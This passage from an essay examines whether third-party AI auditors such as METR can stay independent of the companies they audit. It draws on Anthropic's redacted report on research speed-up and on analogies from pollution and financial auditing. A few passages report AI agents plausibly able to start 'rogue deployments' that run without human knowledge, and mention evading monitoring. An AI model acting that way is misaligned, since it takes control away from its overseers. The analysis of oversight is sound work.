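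That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. But the calculation starts from METR's conclusion and from assumed shares, and its only outside support is a set of emoji votes that METR barely trusted. It shows that the public numbers can be consistent with each other, but they could be consistent even if the hidden evidence contained an error.

### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

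The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can still see the AECI benchmark analysis, which estimates a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide, so the redacted evidence seems to have left considerable doubt even among those who saw it. Readers have little evidence about the cause of the speed-up beyond a few remarks from interviews. According to Mowshowitz, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind this claim, which may be the most important in the document for anyone thinking about next year.

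METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust METR both to report the evidence honestly and to interpret it well. They also can't find out why some of METR's own team disagreed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

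The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the August report from the one METR had reviewed in October. METR had read both the public and private versions. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

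In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this to investors in August. The private version was less firm. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private figures, one leading indicator showed a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the result roughly two rather than less than two.

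Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the public sentence was not false. But a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold, when the company privately thought it might have passed it. METR could point out the difference only because it had seen both versions.

The August figure and METR's November figure also measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period. Under the simple 80-to-20 split, if progress was 2 times the earlier pace with AI and would have been 1.2 times without it, AI was speeding things up by a factor of about 1.7. This is a rough calculation based on a guess, but it shows that the definition can determine whether a threshold of exactly two is met.

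### Trade secrets and the evaluation of evaluators

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder for outsiders to check, but said that rival labs could use the commercially sensitive details to speed up their own research. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing those details could accelerate AI research when the warning is that it is already going too fast.

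In September, six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra had argued for publishing evidence. Cotra works at METR, though not on this project, and had not seen the unredacted report. METR stands to gain if companies let auditors publish more, but Cotra's proposal would also make METR's mistakes easier to find.

Cotra expects published evidence to bring three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it themselves, which is legally and socially awkward to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less than company employees from developing AI faster, could help set safety standards. Outside experts could also judge the auditors. If an auditor explains what it examined and how it analysed it, they can tell whether it was demanding or friendly, so a company benefits less from hiring a friendly one.

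The first benefit is close to what Anthropic fears. Cotra wants companies to learn safety methods from one another's public documents, and Anthropic expects them to learn research methods the same way. For many audits this conflict is manageable. If an auditor describes how a company monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour and a rival copies the method, the public is probably safer, though the auditor might still leave out details that could help someone evade the monitoring. But in an assessment of research speed, much of the evidence about the risk is also evidence about how to do research faster, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some of it from publication.

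Anthropic has given outsiders much less reason to think that it needed to withhold all of the redacted evidence than some of it. An auditor could, for instance, list how many separate measures it saw, and whether each one raised or lowered its estimate and by how much, without revealing the methods behind them. METR's remark that some redactions are hard even to describe suggests that this would not always work. Readers can't tell how often it would, because Anthropic decided what to redact and has published only a general reason for its decisions.

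In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) assessed the same section in Anthropic's February report after seeing material that was not public. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one.

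The review is better evidence of METR's independence than the November assessment, because in it METR told Anthropic plainly that its argument was inadequate. But METR's staff can also miscount answers and misread data, and in November nobody outside METR and Anthropic could check the redacted evidence for such mistakes. Even Cotra, a colleague of the people who wrote the assessment, could say only that the reasons for the finding about AI's share "have been redacted".

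### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. Byrne asked for the full report by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic provided neither. White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and calling the findings serious. White wrote that Anthropic could not give the committee the redacted information because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called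 this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

White's agreement lends the findings some support, because Anthropic has seen the evidence and a company does not lightly endorse a finding that invites regulation. But Anthropic's endorsement can't replace an outside check, because the company supplied the data and would benefit if investors believed its research was speeding up.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and narrowed the request, asking Anthropic to give the committee the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report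 as well, by subpoena if necessary.

Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker as grounds for refusing this second request. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, and Anthropic has already shown the same evidence to METR, which also works with Anthropic's competitors. The company could still object that committees leak, or that more copies would circulate once other parliaments asked. It could reduce those risks by letting a few members or expert advisers read the report on its premises without taking a copy. The advisers would also help because most members of Parliament could not judge an estimate of algorithmic progress by themselves.

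## How auditors come to depend on the companies they audit

As long as the evidence behind METR's November assessment stays redacted, readers have to judge METR partly by its incentives, and ask whether it would have published a finding that Anthropic hated. A simple model of an auditor who cares only about its own interests is unfair to most of the people who do this work, but it helps show where the pressure to withhold such a finding comes from.

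Suppose the auditor finds something damaging. If it reports the finding, it loses its relationship with the company, which is worth V. If it stays silent, it keeps V, but somebody may later expose the silence. The chance of that is q, and exposure would cost the auditor L in reputation, clients or penalties. Silence therefore costs qL on average, and the auditor reports the finding only when

V < qL

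With V = 10 and L = 40, q must exceed 25%.

Restricted access makes an auditor's failures less likely to be discovered. Anyone can take a water sample from the river below a chemical plant, but if an auditor ignores a log on a company's servers, hardly anyone outside the company could find out. Leaked information or a public accident might reveal it, perhaps years later.

V can be smaller than it looks because a company may tolerate criticism. If it drops only half of the auditors who criticise it, an auditor loses 5 on average by reporting, instead of 10, and the threshold falls to 12.5%. A credible promise not to retaliate, which the Evaluator Forum's letter asks for, lowers V in the same way.

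Even an auditor that wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to protect its access, because without it the auditor will find nothing next year. It can persuade itself to drop a small criticism now so that it will still have access when it needs to make a serious one.

### Fees and free tokens

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded auditor. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but is paying Accenture directly because neither kind of funding exists yet.

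The fee is probably not the main worry in this case. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would equal only about 1.4% of one year's revenue. A small auditor with one or two paying clients would be in a much weaker position.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. But it does use "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses. These are a valuable payment in kind, as the $600,000 theft of donated credits showed. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could still pay its staff, but its research would be much more expensive.

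Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view on fees. It argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as auditors in larger and older industries are, and describes a conflict-of-interest policy to accompany that pay. Apollo has a point about scale, since donors can support a few auditors but are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every large AI company.

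Hiding a payment can do more harm than the payment itself. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The announcement included a record FrontierMath score of about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test did not know that OpenAI was the funder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was withholding some problems from OpenAI as a check.

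Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the lack of transparency was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10% and noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch was evidently willing to publish a number that embarrassed its funder. But when readers had to interpret OpenAI's score in December 2024, they had not known until then that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers.

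### Continued access

An auditor that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. METR marks 12 of the 15 entries in its list of model evaluations as partnerships with the developer and the other three as having no company involvement. Those three concern Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. METR says it occasionally evaluates other models independently after their release, but it can then examine only the finished product.

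In the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR described what this dependence did to its pilot with four AI companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication. But METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls:

- Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
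- METR set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest. It mentioned a redaction to readers only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment.
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

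Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, and METR might have done the same in a report on a company it had no reason to please. The lack of comparisons harms readers more, because a customer or legislator would want to know which company is the most careless.

Letting companies leave silently is the most serious of these concessions. If six companies had joined the pilot and the two with the worst results had left, the published report would have covered four companies and read much the same. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out, and an industry-wide finding means less if the companies with the worst results can remove themselves from it.

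METR stands by its conclusions, which were not lenient. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them robust against efforts to shut them down. METR also published its list of concessions voluntarily, which a thoroughly captured auditor would probably not have done.

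### Other business, and the chance of a sale

Nine months before the audit deal, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt the models it is now supposed to audit. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice.

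Accenture and Anthropic depend on each other. Anthropic would not lightly offend such a large customer, but an alarming finding about Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales, even if Anthropic accepted the criticism. No promise from Anthropic can remove that risk. The Evaluator Forum's independence condition would rule out an auditor that does this much other business with the company it audits. Financial auditing has a notorious precedent in Enron, whose auditor also sold it consulting.

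Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) adds that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a reason to avoid findings that would put businesses off AI in general.

A possible sale of the auditor creates another kind of dependence. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire in 2026 as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks were about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work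 of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire turned down the $5 billion acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable without it. In November it became one of OpenAI's four auditors. The refusal is decent evidence that OpenAI can't simply buy Goodfire's goodwill. But the offer could come back, and even a 1% chance of that would be worth about $50 million to Goodfire's shareholders, which is a lot to risk on a hostile report. One of those shareholders is Anthropic, which might welcome bad news about OpenAI. There is no reason to expect these opposing interests to cancel out.

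The conflict of interest may do little harm in this pilot, since Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. It would matter much more if the public relied on Goodfire to clear a model for release.

### Job moves and a shared outlook

Auditors' employees, as well as the organisations themselves, have something to lose by upsetting AI companies. METR needs staff who understand how the newest models work, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has to compete for them directly with the AI companies. An auditor's employee may therefore be examining a future employer, and might hesitate to antagonise people there. METR's November team included someone in roughly this position, who had turned down a job at Anthropic. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its own pilot.

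Staff also move from the companies to the auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left to join METR. Unlike an outsider, a former employee knows where embarrassing files are likely to be, but may also have friends on the audited team and share the company's sense of which problems are normal.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long funded and staffed AI safety work. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

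A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR pointed out that it takes no funding from AI companies. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. The timing is a good defence of the Hugging Face investigation, but it doesn't cover METR's later work inside OpenAI, where the marriage would be a conflict of interest if the same investigator took part.

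The critics' two complaints suggest opposite biases. Friendship with a company might make an auditor too lenient, while ties to effective altruism would more likely make it too alarmed, because many people in the movement already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. An auditor and a company that share this belief can also share its mistakes. Many people at Anthropic and METR expect AI to speed up AI research. If both organizations read an ambiguous graph as a sign of acceleration, neither is being dishonest. The condition V < qL does not cover this case, because nobody is hiding a finding.

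Consultancies and defence contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for its clients, have fewer ties of this kind. But they may have more to sell to the companies, as Accenture does, and less experience with the dangers that worry METR. For now, whichever auditor a government chooses will have some conflict of interest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

The best public evidence against capture is METR's critical May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR called Anthropic's support for its conclusion inadequate. It also wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

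METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered the effects of AI fully automating research, but had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research well before then. METR accepted that the risk was low only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It advised readers to consult its original review rather than the updated one.

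Even so, the review did little to endanger METR's relationship with Anthropic, because it endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to the company. A harder test would come if METR had to report that a model already on sale was too dangerous to sell. No published METR review of an Anthropic model has reached that conclusion, and outsiders can't tell whether this is because the models were safe enough.

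### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on remedies for this dependence involved textile mills and dye factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required certain heavily polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for some of the plants, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

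Under the old rules, an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Proper measurements cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. In the second year, pay also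 depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did.

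| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

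The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but a remaining cluster of readings just under the limit shows that some continued. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This figure is somewhat fragile because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cut pollution were mostly the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

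In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from honest auditors joining the new scheme. Duflo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, better incentives had a large effect on the same firms.

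In terms of the reporting condition, random assignment and the central pool reduced V, because a plant could no longer sack an auditor or withhold its fee. Back-checks raised q. The higher pay may have raised L, since an auditor expelled from the scheme would lose more. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. With back-checks alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as plants hired them.

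The economists tested the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Accuracy pay and back-checks may each have helped, since reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a college had back-checked one of their plants. The study lasted only two years, and the economists warn that back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with auditors.

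### How many reports to check again

Suppose an auditor files 20 reports in a year, four of them false, and an inspector picks three at random for a second audit. The chance that the inspector misses all four false reports is

(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) ≈ 0.49

so the inspector has about a 51% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a second audit always exposes a false report. If it does so only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 37%.

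These odds are good for finding out whether an auditor is honest, but they may still be too low to deter it from falsifying a report. An auditor considering doing so for one particular report faces only a 3 in 20, or 15%, chance that the inspector will pick it. With V = 10 and L = 40, q has to exceed 25%, so the auditor still gains by staying silent. To change that, the inspector would have to check six of the 20 reports, or the penalty would have to rise from 40 to more than 67.

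An auditor that lies in all four cases still expects to gain more than it loses. It protects four relationships worth 40 in total and runs a 51% risk of losing 40, an average loss of about 20. Back-checks at this rate would deter lying only if combined with a bigger penalty or with something that made each relationship worth less to the auditor.

### When there are only a few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most of them could do the same job. AI has only a few capable auditors, and they specialise. A lottery could send a biosecurity group to inspect a training run, which would waste the group's time and the company's. Auditors also need months to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need that kind of preparation.

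Who assigns the auditors matters more than whether they are assigned by lottery. Even with only three auditors, a public body could decide which one audits each company, so no company could choose the most lenient. A central fund doesn't need a large market either. Companies could pay into it in proportion to their size and have no say in which auditors receive the money.

Neither change would address access, which makes up most of V for METR. A legal order backed Gujarat's auditors, and the regulator could close a plant that filed no report. Even so, around three in ten of the plants in the study filed nothing in a given year, and the economists found signs that especially dirty plants were among them under the old rules. AI auditors need a company's invitation, and METR's pilot let companies withdraw without saying anything. METR takes no fees, so a pool that paid its costs but let each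 company turn it away would solve a problem it has already largely avoided.

Back-checks are harder to arrange in a small field like AI auditing. The colleges in Gujarat never competed for the business of the plants they checked, but an AI back-checker would probably be another of the same few auditors. It might be lenient with a colleague who will check its own work next year, or harsh on a rival for contracts. The second team would also need access as deep as the first team's, and the company would have to accept another visit. The two teams' findings would be harder to compare than readings of particles in a chimney, because an AI audit often ends in a judgement on which honest experts differ.

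Having few auditors also makes expulsion a weaker threat. A regulator can expel one firm out of 42 without much trouble, but expelling one out of three might leave nobody to inspect some kinds of risk, and the auditors would know that. On the other hand, an auditor that every government and newspaper relies on has an unusually valuable reputation to lose. DeAngelo similarly argued in 1981 that an accounting firm with many clients has more to lose by covering up for any one of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors a stronger reason to do good work, but add that recent US history suggests this isn't enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, even where a very few firms dominate.

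## How financial auditors are inspected

Financial auditing in the United States is arranged much like AI auditing. A listed company chooses and pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and the investors who rely on the firm's opinion never see the books. Until 2002, American accounting firms policed themselves, mostly by reviewing one another's work. It took a disaster to change this, and a public body has inspected the firms ever since. Finance therefore has more than twenty years' experience of overseeing auditors, a problem that AI auditing has only begun to face.

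### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million. A U.S. Senate investigation of Enron's board found that about $25 million of this was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had helped design some of the deals it then audited. In four of these deals, called the Raptors, Enron claimed to have insured its investments against losses, but the companies that were supposed to cover the losses held little except claims on Enron's own stock. Within a year, Enron had used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported results.

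Andersen's staff voiced their misgivings inside the firm but not to Enron's board. In February 2001, Andersen estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that it could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). A month later, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the account. The chair of Enron's audit committee later told a senator that he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

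Enron's Raptor entities collapsed in October 2001, and the company was bankrupt by December. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up its US licences in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the damage to the firm's reputation kept it from coming back.

### What Congress changed

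The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies and punish those that break its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The board's money comes from a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, so an accounting firm can't cut off its inspector's funding.

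The act also bars auditors from selling their clients many other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Enron's directors had praised Andersen's "integrated audit", which combined outside auditing with internal auditing and consulting and would now be illegal. The partner who leads an audit has to hand it over after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. A new partner has no old friendships at the client to protect, but the firm would still lose the same fee if the client left.

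Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors, a power the Gujarat experiment took away from clients. But Congress moved the decision from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors, and relied on inspection to address the problems that remained.

### From the working papers to the published report

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, a firm that audits more than 100 listed companies is inspected every year, and a smaller firm at least once every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which parts of them, and the firm has no say. They pick some audits at random, but most because something looks risky, such as the client's industry or the auditor's record. At the firms inspected annually, 71% of the audits chosen in 2019 were risk-based and 22% random, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB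 Inspections* (2021). The other 7% went to a team that compared how different firms handled the same topic.

The inspectors then read the working papers, which are the auditor's record of what it tested, the evidence it obtained and how it reached its conclusions. Firms must keep these papers for seven years and make them detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to follow. The inspectors also interview the people who did the audit, but they do not have direct access to the client's managers or books.

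An inspection tests whether the auditor had good grounds for its opinion, not whether the accounts were right. If a bank sets aside $200 million for bad loans, the inspectors look for evidence that the auditor tested the assumptions behind that figure. If the auditor accepted the figure without testing those assumptions, the audit is deficient even if $200 million turns out to be exactly right.

When inspectors suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then describe it in a written comment, and the firm can reply. The firm later sees a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. Once the board has issued the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. This all happens in private. The SEC sometimes intervenes, and PCAOB (2026) records a change to one report after an SEC decision.

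| Part of the report | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed | Anyone, but the client appears only as "Issuer A" |
| I.B | Other breaches of auditing standards or rules | Anyone |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence | Anyone |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's quality control | Nobody outside for 12 months, and never if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction |

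The threat to publish Part II gives firms a reason to fix their problems, and the board does carry it out. In September 2026, the board released withheld passages from two earlier reports because the firms had not dealt with the criticisms in time (PCAOB, 2026). But because of this confidentiality, shareholders can't tell from the report whether their company's audit was one of the deficient ones.

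### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB published its 2025 results for the six largest US firms on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
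| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Deficiency rates have risen as well as fallen since inspections began. The combined rate for the four biggest firms was 12% in 2020 and then more than doubled, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. Smaller firms tend to have higher rates. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected in 2024 at 39%.

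PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the inspected audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or over time, so the 39% figure should not be read as the share of all audits that were deficient. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, of which 200 are risky and 800 are ordinary. If 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the ordinary ones are deficient, the firm's true rate is 10%. If inspectors take three-quarters of their sample from the risky group and the rest at random from all 1,000, they will find deficiencies in about 25% of the audits they inspect. If they take only half from the risky group the next year, the figure drops to 20%, even though the firm's work has not improved.

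A separate deficiency rate for the randomly selected audits would avoid this problem, but there are too few of them to make it reliable. At the 2019 proportion, 64 inspected audits would include about 14 random ones. If 19% of a firm's audits had deficiencies, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of those 14 did.

A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Across the 312 audits inspected at these six firms, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents auditors, counts only one that led a company to correct its published accounts. Most deficiencies may be harmless, but inspectors may also have missed errors in the accounts because they can't examine the clients' books.

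EY's results show that even a large change can be hard to interpret. Inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, is sceptical and puts the odds of such a fall happening by luck at about 1 in 6,000. The other possible explanations are better audits, a different selection of audits, or more lenient inspectors.

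Kramer suspects the PCAOB was lenient. When the rates fell the year before, it published a study of the improvement, but this time it offered no explanation. In 2025 it dated its reports on all four big firms the same day, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings. The PCAOB's new chair and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

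This evidence is thin, and Kramer admits that any answer is speculative. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, so a clean inspection report is as hard for them to interpret as a clean audit report.

### The PCAOB's uncertain future

In April 2025, draft legislation proposed moving the PCAOB's duties to the SEC, CPA Practice Advisor reported. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and made it reduce its staff.

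In June 2026, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). According to NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*, the board is considering spending less effort on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control. There is a case for this, since one bad procedure can spoil hundreds of audits. But findings about quality control go into Part II, so the public would see less of what inspectors find unless the reporting rules also change. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed scrapping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

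In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The PCAOB is still at work, and in November it published new agendas for its standards and rules after its first public consultation on them (Prickett (2026), *PCAOB publishes agendas for setting standards and rules following first public consultation*). But its recent history shows how exposed to politics an inspector can be when one agency appoints its board and approves its budget.

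### How KPMG got the list

Political pressure can weaken an inspector, and so can a firm that hires the inspector's staff. In 2014 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected the year before. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), Sweet arrived in May 2015 with a hard drive of confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Sweet testified that a superior soon told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG does not appear to have changed any working papers that year, because it had already locked nearly all the audit files.

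The next list came earlier in the year, in March 2016. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had followed Sweet to KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients on it. KPMG had already signed these audits, but the rules gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the papers for seven banks and suggested revisions. To hide the purpose, a partner told the audit teams that this was routine work on 35 banks.

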